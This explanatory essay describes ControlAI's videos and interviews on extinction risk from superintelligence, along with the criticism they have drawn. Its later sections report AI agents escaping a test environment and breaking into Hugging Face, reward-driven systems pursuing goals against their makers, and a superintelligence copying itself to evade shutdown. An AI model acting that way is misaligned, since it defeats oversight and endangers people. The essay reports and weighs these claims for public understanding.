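# ControlAI's videos on AI extinction risk, with Connor Leahy and other public figures

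## What ControlAI is and why it makes videos

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that campaigns for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI, arguing that such AI could kill everyone. Andrea Miotti, its chief executive, founded it in Britain in October 2023, and it now also works in the United States, Canada and Germany. Much of its contact with the public is through videos: explainers made with YouTube creators, interviews with its US director Connor Leahy, and short clips of scientists, politicians and heads of AI companies talking about the danger. Its team had fewer than 15 people, according to its report on the previous year's work (ControlAI, 2026).

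On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". It says ASI could arrive before 2030 and that nobody has a method for controlling it. Extinction risk is the chance that such a system kills all humans. ControlAI distinguishes this risk from job losses, deepfakes and the other harms people associate with AI, though it did not always do so.

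### From deepfakes to extinction

ControlAI's first campaign opposed Responsible Scaling Policies, documents in which an AI company promises to add safeguards as its models grow more capable. The big AI companies were promoting these policies before the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI argued that the policies would in practice let companies build ever stronger systems without limits. The organisation credits itself with keeping an endorsement of scaling out of the summit's communiqué, but this is hard to check because dozens of governments contributed to the text.

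Another early campaign concerned the European Union's AI Act. A third, from December 2023 to June 2024, sought a ban on deepfakes, meaning AI-generated voices, images or videos that a reasonable person would take for real. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 British legislators backed the proposal. In January 2024, in TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, Leahy, who was then running an AI safety company, presented deepfake rules as a first step towards averting extinction.

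This variety was partly due to funding. Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, writes that ControlAI started with short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", and that these covered extinction "but also many other things". Alfour, who devised the organisation's present strategy, published the essay on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, called the deepfake campaign misleading, said it relied on cherry-picked statistics, and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, defend the campaign as "a sincere effort" against a problem that deserves legislation. They say they have since changed their minds about where to put their effort, and that ControlAI has worked only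 on extinction risk from superintelligence since the end of 2024.

The new strategy is called the Direct Institutional Plan. Staff contact every lawmaker they can, explain the risk and the proposed remedy in plain words, and ask them to act.

### The ban, and how public opinion is supposed to produce it

ControlAI wants national laws that prohibit the development of superintelligence, and an international agreement modeled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties. A coalition of countries would enforce the agreement through inspections and, if necessary, sanctions. Miotti and colleagues estimate that with $50 million a year they would have about a 10% chance of achieving this, a figure they say comes mostly from gut feeling.

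ControlAI pursues this aim by informing the public about superintelligence, helping people write to their representatives, and briefing lawmakers. ControlAI says that its staff have briefed more than 400 lawmakers since November 2024, and that over 125 lawmakers in Britain and 30 in Canada support the campaign.

Miotti and colleagues want to involve the public because they think the ministers and officials who would have to negotiate the ban seldom take a bold position on their own initiative. In their view, officials respond to what colleagues, advisers and family talk about, to the news, to the legislature, and to what they expect voters to do. A ban would also require a country to give up some of the economic and military advantage that better AI would bring, and officials would ignore a demand for that from one small faction. Officials therefore need to hear the concern from many sources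 at once. Video is the obvious way for fifteen people to reach an electorate, since they can brief members of a parliament one at a time but not every voter.

### Connor Leahy

Leahy built language models before he became a campaigner. In 2019 he was a student at the Technical University of Munich, and TIME traces his conviction that AI was going to kill everyone to an evening at a hackathon there, when he ran OpenAI's GPT-2 on his laptop. OpenAI had at first withheld the full model, and Leahy put together a system in his dormitory room to train a similar one. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to reproduce GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, and release the result for free. Its GPT-J, released in June 2021, was then the world's largest open model of that type. In 2022 he founded Conjecture, a London company for research on alignment (getting AI systems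 to pursue what their makers intend), with Alfour and Sid Black, a colleague from EleutherAI. He led Conjecture until March 2026, when he announced that it was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised, as its US director.

Sources disagree on whether Leahy also co-founded ControlAI. Best of AI's *Sunak’s global AI safety summit risks achieving very little, warns tech boss* (2023), a digest of an October 2023 Guardian article, describes Leahy as launching "a campaign called Control AI". Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* lists him as co-founder and adviser, citing a source that dates the founding to November 2023, a month later than ControlAI does. However, ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti* calls Miotti "the founder and CEO", and ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* credits Leahy with founding EleutherAI and Conjecture but gives his ControlAI title only as US Executive Director.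 Most likely, Leahy was the campaign's best-known spokesman in its first weeks, and reporters mistook him for a founder. Miotti is best described as the founder, and Leahy as an early adviser who later became US director.

### Awareness as the bottleneck

The case for making videos rests on a claim by Miotti and colleagues that most people, including lawmakers, have never heard that leading figures in AI fear it could wipe out humanity. They base this on more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of whom had never had anyone explain the risk to them. They blame the experts, saying that many researchers at AI companies worry about extinction in private but talk in public about something milder. Their best example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator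 asked him whether he had had jobs in mind, Altman did not correct the misreading and talked about employment.

The next step in the argument is that people quickly understand the danger once told about it. On this view, they need no technical knowledge to see that building something enormously powerful that nobody understands or can predict is a bad idea, and most will happily leave the details to experts.

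If both of these things are true, clever arguments add little compared with repetition. The three messages are that AI could cause human extinction, that the people who know most about it say so, and that governments should prohibit superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues expect that an average person must see each message at least seven to ten times to remember it, so they want a far larger advertising budget than they have. The number is a rule of thumb from marketing, with some academic support. They also believe that the fiftieth viewing still does some good, because the message is unfamiliar and because they want people to raise the subject with friends or change their vote, which asks more of them than buying a product. They admit that no academic research supports this second belief. Existing studies are mostly about selling products.

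Alfour describes the same idea as a pipeline with four stages: attention, information, persuasion and action. A campaigner gets people's attention, with advertisements for the public and cold emails for politicians, then tells them about the situation, gets them to care, and gets them to act. In Alfour's experience persuasion is "literally the easiest step", because everybody already wants to stay alive, and ControlAI more or less skips it. He complains that most organisations working on AI policy act as if persuasion were the difficult stage. They worry about seeming respectable and about the Overton window, the range of opinions a politician can voice without looking extreme, so they talk to lawmakers about more immediate and less alarming problems.

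He has some evidence. By February 2026, 112 British lawmakers had signed ControlAI's campaign statement, and the organisation says that about half of those it briefs sign. Policy experts had warned him that politicians would not listen to any talk of extinction, and they were wrong about that. An older poll also supports him, although people commit to nothing by agreeing with a pollster. More than a year before ControlAI began its present campaign, Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that 60% of respondents in a British survey by ControlAI and the pollster YouGov endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

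Signing the campaign statement does not commit a politician to very much either. Those who sign agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and call for Britain to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI, but not for a ban. One reader of Alfour's essay counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories; the rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. He looked up what five signatories had been saying about AI and found one speech on superintelligence. For the others he found nothing, or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and the climate cost of data centres. He also noted that a parliamentary motion about the harms of chatbots had collected 33 signatures from MPs that month.

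A second reader criticized the pipeline itself. He suggested that information may be enough to get a politician to sign a vague statement, but that passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money takes real persuasion, the kind that changes how a person sees the world. Alfour answered that he is building a sequence of public acts, each harder than the one before, and that he would like a sharper test of which acts are "real". The meetings show that ignorance was an obstacle and that an honest conversation often removes it. They cannot yet show that persuasion stays easy when the request is harder to grant, which seems to be the crux. The meetings also let people ask questions and get answers in person, so applying the results to a stranger watching a video on a phone requires a further assumption.

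### Only extinction

ControlAI's staff talk about extinction risk from superintelligence and avoid other concerns about AI. Miotti and colleagues count it as a failure if someone on the team spends time pushing "job loss", "AI ethics" or "autonomous weapons". ControlAI includes a lawmaker's public declaration in its tally only if it explicitly mentions AI extinction risk or the prevention of superintelligence.

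Their reason is that vague dislike of AI produces weak policy. A ban involves painful trade-offs, so at every stage somebody will propose a half-measure, and a public that merely finds AI unpleasant will accept it. Only people who believe their survival depends on the ban will hold out for a full one. They cite environmentalism as a warning. In their view, it took in anyone who liked nature, became entangled with anti-capitalist politics, and ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have helped with climate change.

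The deepfake campaign predates this rule and would have broken it. ControlAI may want the rule because a politician's general unease about AI is easy to mistake for agreement about superintelligence, as the reader's search through the signatories' public remarks suggests. But the rule narrows the audience, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broader coalition instead.

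### The Statement on AI Risk

ControlAI's campaign asks people to defer to experts, and its main evidence of what experts think is the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Leahy, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever as the three most cited living scientists in the field.

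ControlAI slightly overstates what this sentence says. The headline on its home page says that top experts consider AI "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The signatories listed the two together as priorities but did not compare the size of the risks. They also did not call for a ban, and several of them run companies that are trying to build the technology. Miotti and colleagues offer an argument for going further. They concede that some experts have plans for building superintelligence safely, but say that no plan has wide agreement, while nearly everyone accepts that a system nobody builds cannot kill anyone. That is true, but a signatory can accept it and still want to build superintelligence.

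The statement also has a more practical weakness. Alfour shows it to lawmakers more often than any other evidence, but he says it is getting old and that the people involved have been less explicit since. Most lawmakers had never heard of it. Miotti and colleagues report that some find it unconvincing because they would expect someone who thinks the human race will die to do more than sign a statement once.

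Video lets ControlAI put the same people, and others, in front of the public repeatedly. An explainer is a scripted film that explains the whole argument to viewers with no background, often on the channel of a YouTube creator they already follow. In an interview, usually with Leahy, a host can push back and the audience can judge the person as well as the argument. A clip is a short excerpt from an interview, speech or hearing, posted on social media. It has room for very little argument, but it can show a Nobel laureate or the head of an AI company saying that AI might kill us all. It is also short enough for someone to see many times.

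## Explainer videos made with YouTube creators

ControlAI has its own YouTube channel, but few people watch it, and its best-known explainers are on other people's channels. ControlAI counts 14 videos made with creators between December 2024 and January 2026. Those creators have more than 20 million subscribers combined. ControlAI paid for some of the videos, but its tally does not list prices or identify the paid ones. Miotti explained the approach to The Washington Post in April 2026, saying that much of the public, himself included, now gets its information from creators. The report also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

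The collaborations have continued since that count. In 2026 the science YouTuber known as Professor Dave published a long conversation with ControlAI's founder. It followed up a summer 2025 video that he ended by directing viewers to the organisation.

### Who approaches whom, and who writes the script

Campaigners usually contact creators first. ControlAI offers to brief creators about superintelligence and help them produce their videos, and AI safety groups in general tend to approach science educators and people who already post about AI. *What's going on in video in AI safety these days*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes Explainable AI, an intermediary that pairs creators with research organisations and has run a campaign for ControlAI's papers.

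Some creators react badly to being asked. Carl Brown, a software developer with a channel called Internet of Bugs, says that ControlAI contacted him about collaborating and that he disliked what he found when he looked into it. His remark appears in fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025). In September 2026 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder titled a video *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*, a title that Worrall (2026) repeats. Such an offer need not come from ControlAI, since the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit worried about AI, has funded 30 projects of this kind and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

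ControlAI's share of the writing varies. Miotti co-wrote the script for a film by the channel Rational Animations, and ControlAI's staff commented on it over several rounds. MinuteEarth, a channel that makes short animated science videos, credits its script to one of its own staff. For comparison, *Nice 1min 80,000 Hours ad on YouTube video* includes a first-hand account of an ordinary sponsorship, a one-minute advertisement for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The person who negotiated it for the charity approved both the script and the finished film, but encouraged creators to use their own tone because viewers respond better to it. ControlAI had a bigger part in Rational Animations' script, which was for the whole film.

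Disclosure also varies. Rational Animations ends its film by thanking its "friends at ControlAI", whose support it says made the film possible. Most people would take that to mean money, but anyone who stops watching early won't hear it. MinuteEarth directs viewers to ControlAI's campaign page in the first line of its video description, without saying there whether ControlAI paid for anything. SciShow, a large science channel, was more explicit about an episode it made with a different campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. It opens the description of *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous* by stating that it produced the episode in partnership with the institute.

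### From chatbots to "machine gods"

The Rational Animations film, *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?* (2025), sets out ControlAI's argument at length. Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, wrote it with Miotti. They adapted it from The Compendium, a long online argument that AI could cause human extinction, whose authors include Leahy, Alfour and Miotti. The channel posted the full script on LessWrong.

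Frost and Miotti (2025) start *RA x ControlAI video* by quoting the Statement on AI Risk in full. They then plot AI capabilities as a line on a chart, from GPT-2, which could answer short factual questions in 2019, to GPT-3.5, which could write simple software in 2022, to models that could pass PhD-level exams by 2025. They spend the rest of the film extending the line upwards through four stages and asking what each would mean for people.

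The film first extrapolates from AI progress to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do whatever a human could do on a computer. The narrator answers people who think AI does not "really" understand anything by saying that a chess program beats the world champion whether or not it understands chess. He answers people who expect progress to hit a wall by saying that others have predicted walls for years and been wrong. Neither reply proves that AGI is coming, but the argument has merit, and it looks stronger now than when the film came out because AI has kept improving.

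The narrator makes a much stronger claim in this part, that "fundamental principles of computation" suggest a large enough model could do any intellectual task a human can. The universal approximation theorem appears on screen. Roughly, the theorem is that for any continuous function and any margin of error, some neural network stays within that margin. Readers on LessWrong pointed out that polynomials and sums of sine waves have the same property, and nobody expects those to do every intellectual task a human can. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will find the right network, or whether that network will handle inputs unlike its training data. It also sets no practical limit on the network's size. One reader compared the number of neurons it may need to the number of entries in a lookup table. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, a full table would need 2^784 entries,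 or about 10^236. A member of the Rational Animations team eventually agreed that the critics seemed broadly right and called it an honest mistake, but said the script's main author still disagreed.

The step from AGI to recursive self-improvement, where each generation of AI builds a better one, is close to a deduction. If AGI can do any job that people do at a computer, and AI research is such a job, then AGI can do AI research. It is less clear how fast the loop would run, because researchers need chips and time for experiments as well as ideas, and improvements may get harder to find. Frost and Miotti assume that every innovation will help the AIs discover the next one, but they give no argument that this outweighs these difficulties.

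To get from there to superintelligence, the film lists advantages that software has over people. Companies can run millions of copies of one model, the copies work faster than people, and they can share any improvement one of them finds. AI also tends not to stop at the human level. In board games and facial recognition, it reached that level years ago and kept improving. The narrator then asks viewers to imagine an average person who has memorised the internet, reads and writes ten times faster, and can clone himself and edit the clones' brains. This makes it quite believable that AI could overtake any individual. But the film sets a much higher bar for superintelligence, which it defines as AI more capable than all of humanity combined, and it supports that part only with the assurance that it is "easy to see".

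The fourth stage is called "incomprehensible machine gods", a label the narrator admits is somewhat fanciful. As evidence that physics would allow far better technology than ours, he says that a modern smartphone has a million times the memory of the computer on the Apollo moon missions, and that DNA is about a million times denser again. The film then asserts that self-improvement would continue until no improvements were left. The evidence does not establish this, but the film would lose little by leaving the stage out, because the argument for extinction does not depend on it.

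The film does need a reason to think that a superintelligence would wipe us out. It has decent support for one half of this, because people can still get around the safeguards on today's models and researchers can see only fragments of how a model reaches its choices. For the other half, it offers the analogy that when we want to build a skyscraper and an ant hill is in the way, we don't hate the ants, we just have other priorities. A LessWrong commenter found this irritating. He argued that humans hunted bison and passenger pigeons out of greed and ignorance, whereas the most intelligent people tend to be more conscientious, and that models that learn from human writing should pick up some human concern. He was more worried about somebody deliberately telling a powerful AI to do harm.

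Another commenter replied with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He added that John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the last century, had wanted to bomb the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. This rebuts the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, but it doesn't show that indifference is likely, which the film needs to show if it calls extinction the "default path". I think most of the disagreement between ControlAI and its more thoughtful critics is about how likely indifference is, and the script has only a few sentences on it.

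The narrator ends by proposing to stop, "or at least slow things down", until there are institutions and a science of control to match the technology. This is milder than ControlAI's own remedy, since he does not ask for a ban on superintelligence. Viewers can join ControlAI through its website, which is linked in the description. The script also includes a mistaken claim that ControlAI has made elsewhere, that "the founders of every top AI company" have warned about extinction. A reader knew of no such warning from the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Rational Animations conceded that it had written the line before DeepSeek counted as a top company.

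A LessWrong administrator liked the film but objected to its ending. The administrator argued that viewers who follow a link to one organisation will also see its later campaigns, and will feel used if those are misleading, as the administrator believed the deepfake campaign had been. Rational Animations agreed that general advice would have aged better. ControlAI had already dropped deepfakes by then, so that particular worry has not come true, but a channel that sends its viewers to an organisation still cannot control what the organisation does later.

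### Shorter videos and a 17-second trick

MinuteEarth's video, *Three Specific Ways AI Could Kill Us All*, starts with how an AI would kill people, which Frost and Miotti never describe. Goldenberg takes it as given that "misaligned" AI is dangerous and asks what it could do if it decided to kill us. Unlike in the ant comparison, the AI here intends the harm. The description defines three terms for viewers who want to look further and lists eight references, including papers on AI deception, biological threats and power-seeking AI. The premise does little to persuade viewers who doubt that AI would ever turn on us, but those who cannot picture the danger may get more from this video than from a chart.

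Siliconversations, then a fairly obscure channel, released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You* on 30 May 2025. The trick is to email your representatives with ControlAI's tool, which takes 17 seconds. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the video relentless because its entire point is to get viewers to send the email, while other creators talk about AI risk in general and leave a link. According to the essay, this focus is why the video produced far more emails per view than the Rational Animations film.

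The title is worded like a household tip, with a precise number, a "trick" and a threat to "you", and it doesn't mention superintelligence, politics or ControlAI. The 17 seconds are accurate enough, but the rest is a stretch, since one email will not stop anything and the plan depends on thousands of people sending them. Still, such wording can decide whether anybody watches. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk on his channel Species, told a meeting of creators in Berkeley about a video that flopped with "blackmail" in its title. The video became a hit after he changed the word to "murder", based on a detail deep in an Anthropic paper.

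ControlAI has less need to attract viewers on its own website, because visitors are already there. The site has a short introductory video beside five sentences, which begin with a definition of superintelligence and end with the need to prevent anyone from building it. ControlAI states each step without arguing for it, and a button for contacting a representative is always nearby.

### The dispute over SciShow

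ControlAI sponsored *We've Lost Control of AI*, a late 2025 episode of SciShow hosted by Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube. Green describes AI as a black box that imitates a person's agency, though no one really knows how. He compares its development with that of atomic power, cites the Statement on AI Risk, and recommends ControlAI at the end. Brown responded with a video called *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, and the essay on fromjason.xyz followed.

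fromjason.xyz calls ControlAI the episode's financier, as distinct from a sponsor who buys a slot in a video the channel would have made anyway. A reviewer who discusses iPads and then advertises a screen protector has kept the two apart, but here "the video itself is the advertisement". This is the critics' best point. Viewers can skip an advertisement in the middle of a video; they cannot easily tell which parts of a whole episode owe something to the sponsor. Joe Hanson, who presents a science series on PBS, calls the audience's trust "our currency" in Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos*, an article about a later controversy in which Green apologised for relying too much on ChatGPT. ControlAI is paying for the use of that trust, whoever writes the script.

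The same essay accuses Green of reading out the Statement on AI Risk almost word for word while dropping "extinction". In a rough transcript at the end of an earlier draft, fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green and the case of the missing spine*, Green instead says in his own words that the signatories warn about "addressing the risk of AI", and starts quoting only at "should be a global priority". So he did not alter a quotation, but his paraphrase turns a warning about human extinction into one about risk in general, which is odd given ControlAI's extinction-only rule. According to the essay, the video's description also leaves out the word, although ControlAI's linked page used it three times.

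The complaint about omitted sources concerns the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for international limits on AI. The Call lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and does not mention extinction. The essay treats it as the "actual" statement that Nobel laureates signed, and wrongly says the Statement on AI Risk is not. Green's quoted words come from the Statement on AI Risk, which is two years older, and at least two of its signatories have since won Nobel Prizes: Hinton in physics and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in chemistry.

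Brown makes the complaint more carefully. In the sources for his second video, *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, he correctly identifies the statement that SciShow quoted and lists many laureates who signed only the Red Lines call. Green could fairly have mentioned that call, but doing so would hardly have embarrassed his sponsor. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, is on Brown's list of people who signed only that call, and she endorses ControlAI's campaign on its home page.

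Brown also thinks the comparison with atomic power is false. He contrasts the six and a half years between the announcement of nuclear fission and Hiroshima with the much longer history of neural networks. That contrast depends on which starting points one chooses, and "lying" is a strong word for the comparison. He disputes OpenAI's claim to a medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but this matters less now that AFP has reported perfect scores by two AI systems at the 2026 contest. He also notes that Anthropic had disabled Claude's safeguards in a bioweapons test that Green discusses. Viewers ought to know that, though testers have good reason to disable safeguards if they want to learn what a model can do.

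Both critics suspect that talk of extinction serves the AI companies by making their products sound powerful and distracting from present harms. Brown says ControlAI seems to him like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". In the conversation with Professor Dave, ControlAI's founder agreed that companies exaggerate what their technology can do, but argued that extinction is a poor sales pitch, because anyone who believes in the risk should want to stop the companies from building superintelligence, and their valuations would suffer. If Apple started a nuclear weapons programme, he said, nobody would assume it was promoting the next iPhone. Political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI attack the movement as "doomers", which supports his argument. The critics' suspicion has some basis, since some of the movement's biggest donors were early investors in Anthropic, but it is hard to reconcile with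 a campaign to outlaw what Anthropic and its rivals are trying to build.

In a statement to The Washington Post, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, Green wrote that he wants viewers to understand the technology by hearing a range of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders, and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill us. He wrote that he takes all of them seriously. His own answer was "I dunno". He leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but added that he is a very optimistic person.

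In his reply, he explains his motives but doesn't address the missing word, and people who saw only the SciShow episode won't see the balance on his personal channel. He also doubts the central claim of the video he presented, one of ControlAI's most prominent. Professor Dave is similarly unsure. He finds the experiments on misbehaving models very convincing and the charge of hype somewhat convincing, and told his viewers that he doesn't know his precise position. ControlAI evidently doesn't require its partners to share its beliefs, as long as they tell viewers about the danger and where to go next.

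## Connor Leahy's interviews and the clips of public figures

Leahy believes ControlAI's warning and has to defend it in interviews, whereas Hank Green could present it while doubting it. In *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy*, on ControlAI's own podcast, host Max Winga talks to Miotti and Leahy, who was then still running Conjecture, about what could be done to prevent extinction. But most of Leahy's interviews are on other people's shows, where the host has less reason to agree with him.

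The shows that have featured Leahy have very different audiences. StationLM, a podcast index, lists him in an October 2025 episode of Making Sense, the author Sam Harris's show, and a month later in The Last Invention, as a representative of the "doomers". In December he talked for two hours with James Smith, who sells online fitness coaching. The notes to *The Problem With The AI Apocalypse* (2025), an episode of The Problem With..., advertise testosterone tests and wrongly call Leahy ControlAI's founder. In March 2026 he spent an hour and a half on The Peter McCormack Show, and in July he talked for about as long with Robert Wright, who writes about evolution and religion. In *The Ideology Behind AI*, Wright (2026) was mostly interested in what the people running AI companies believe and want.

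Leahy also appeared in June on the Australian ABC's investigative programme Four Corners. According to TV Blackbox's *AI’s rapid rise under the microscope on FOUR CORNERS* (2026), the episode covered data centres, lobbying and Australian policy, so extinction can only have been part of it. In August he was on the progressive American news programme Democracy Now!, and around September he was on TechCrunch's Equity podcast. AInauten's *Superintelligence is coming. Should we let it?* reproduces the Equity blurb. The Practivist Pod, a podcast for progressive activists, released *Safeguarding AI with Connor Leahy* on 29 September. The episode notes also list appearances on Fox News, CNN and the BBC.

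Leahy tells all these people much the same thing, often in the same words. This fits ControlAI's belief in repetition, but he doesn't control what else comes up. Joel Beasley, who hosts a podcast for technology managers, invited him because of a clip about why young people aren't having children. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, they discuss zoo animals, dating apps and anorexia in South Korea, and Beasley gets to the superintelligence ban 37 minutes into the 55-minute episode. ControlAI's staff are supposed to talk only about extinction, but Leahy can't really do that as a guest, and the other subjects are probably why some of these hosts want him.

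### Grown, not written

His argument starts with how engineers make AI. They write every instruction in ordinary software, but they make a language model by training a neural network on huge amounts of text, which adjusts billions of numbers inside it. Leahy says that multiplying and adding those numbers in the right order gives you ChatGPT, but nobody knows what the numbers mean. He likes to cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that we understand maybe 3% of what goes on inside. Leahy was already describing AI as "grown" in a 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*.

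In a German interview from the middle of 2026, Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*, the host objected to Leahy that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, says thousands of engineers know exactly how these systems work. Leahy compared this to an oil executive denying climate change, which questions Huang's motives but doesn't show that he is wrong. Leahy gave a better answer in the same reply. He said that engineers know many recipes for training a better model, but understand what happens inside it about as well as neuroscientists understand thoughts. Neuroscientists can look at every part of a brain and perhaps tell that its owner wants to move an arm, but they can't read what the person is thinking. The host also said that researchers at Google DeepMind had told him they couldn't explain their systems in detail.

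Beasley compared AI to children, though he didn't mean it as an objection. He said that raising children had prepared him for AI, because they are also intelligent beings that you grow and train, and it's hard to get them to do anything. Leahy answered by talking at length about how little anyone understands intelligence. But parents bring up decent people without knowing any neuroscience, so not understanding how a mind works isn't enough to make it dangerous. AI is different because children are born with human instincts, and none of them grows up to be more powerful than everyone else put together.

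### Controlling something smarter than everyone

Leahy usually presents the next step of the argument as a question. In a clip from November 2025, he asks, if you make something smarter than all humans and don't know how to control it, "how exactly does that turn out well for ..." He expects millions or billions of copies of such an AI to beat people at business, science, politics and war, leaving people no way to earn or fight for the land, food and energy they need. When the German host suggested that new technology always creates new jobs, Leahy replied that nobody hires chimpanzees. He also rejected a universal basic income, because people couldn't tax a superintelligence stronger than they were.

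The German host asked why we couldn't just pull the plug on an AI, and Leahy told him to imagine doing that to Google, which has servers everywhere, lawyers who would sue and guards who would stop him at the door. A company earning a fortune from its AI also wouldn't want to turn it off. This explains why a private citizen couldn't shut down an AI, but a government can overrule the lawyers. Leahy himself discusses a case in which the White House had the AI model Fable taken off the market. His answer therefore depends on his other claim, that a superintelligence would copy itself to servers around the world before anyone acted.

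Paul Christiano, who invented one of the main methods for training chatbots to behave and recently joined OpenAI's board, agrees with more of this than one might expect. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting us control superintelligence. He hopes that AIs will work out a solution while they are improving one another. Leahy measures the task in human labour, as fifty years or three generations of work by the best scientists. AIs doing research day and night could shorten that a lot, but somebody would have to trust their results before anyone had found a way to make such AIs trustworthy, which is a big gamble. Leahy is right that nobody has a reliable method now, but he hasn't shown that nobody could find one in time.

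Leahy's own estimates are loose. When the German host asked whether it would already be too late if development stopped that day, he first put the chance at 30 to 40%, then 20%, then 10 to 20%, and finally "maybe 10%". He also said that few experts expect superintelligence to take more than ten years. He may be right about the experts he talks to, but in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, expects superintelligence in 2027.

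### An adversary, not a weapon

In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Leahy says the systems AI companies are building are neither tools nor weapons: "They are adversaries." This is his answer to anyone who says America must build superintelligence before China, since a weapon would help whoever has it but an adversary would not. Ashby (2026), *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, summarises an August 2026 video in which Leahy says that any nation that builds superintelligence will be destroyed, so it doesn't matter who is first. He told the German host that having your own superintelligence doesn't protect you, because it will shoot you in the back too.

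Leahy points to reinforcement learning to explain why an AI would turn on its makers. In this method, developers reward a system for success, much as one trains a dog with treats. He says researchers have known since the 1980s that such systems become "extremely sociopathic" because they care only about the reward. His favourite example is from the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

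Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks this is the wrong lesson. In Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argues that the agents pursued a goal OpenAI had trained them to pursue, and that basic precautions would have prevented the escape. She says talk of machines going rogue shifts blame away from the company and makes its products sound unstoppable. She compares the agents to nuclear reactors, which can also run out of control, as at Chernobyl, without anyone concluding that they are intelligent.

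Khlaaf is right about the negligence, and "adversary" does suggest a malice that the incident didn't show. But Leahy is worried about a system that pursues its goal through whatever its makers forgot to secure, which doesn't require malice and is consistent with Khlaaf's account. They disagree about whether competent engineers could still contain such a system once it was much cleverer than they were, and an escape from a badly secured test can't settle that. Both want compulsory government oversight.

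The German host also raised an argument from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thinks a superintelligence would be wise and have no interest in harming us, just as we don't kill ants out of malice. Leahy answered much as the Rational Animations film does, that people build over ants without hating them, but he added that humans, unlike ants, have atomic bombs. This strengthens his answer, because it gives the AI a reason to get rid of us even if it doesn't need our land.

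There is also some evidence that AI needn't be hostile. Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem quite nice, and Patel calls this an important crux between them. As an example of "AI psychosis", Leahy described a friend, a brilliant safety researcher, who gave up his project because he had come to believe that Claude, Anthropic's AI, has true goodness in it and could be left to run the world. The label is understandable, since the friend also wanted to create a Buddhist religion for AI. But pleasant behaviour in today's models is at least weak evidence about later ones, and calling somebody crazy doesn't answer that evidence. The best reply is that a model may behave well only while people can still correct it.

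If nobody can control superintelligence, no country gains by building it. But this argument works only if control really is impossible, and governments would have to believe that it is. One chapter of the conversation with Wright is titled "ASI is a worse bet than Russian roulette", which implies some chance of winning. A government might take that bet if it thought its odds were decent and its rival's intentions terrible. Christiano worries that China could steal superintelligence from American labs, but this would hardly matter if everyone who had it lost equally.

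### Where the ban would begin

Leahy wants governments to treat superintelligence like a nuclear bomb, which is illegal even to try to build. Beasley asked him how many billions of parameters separate ordinary AI from the kind he wants to ban.

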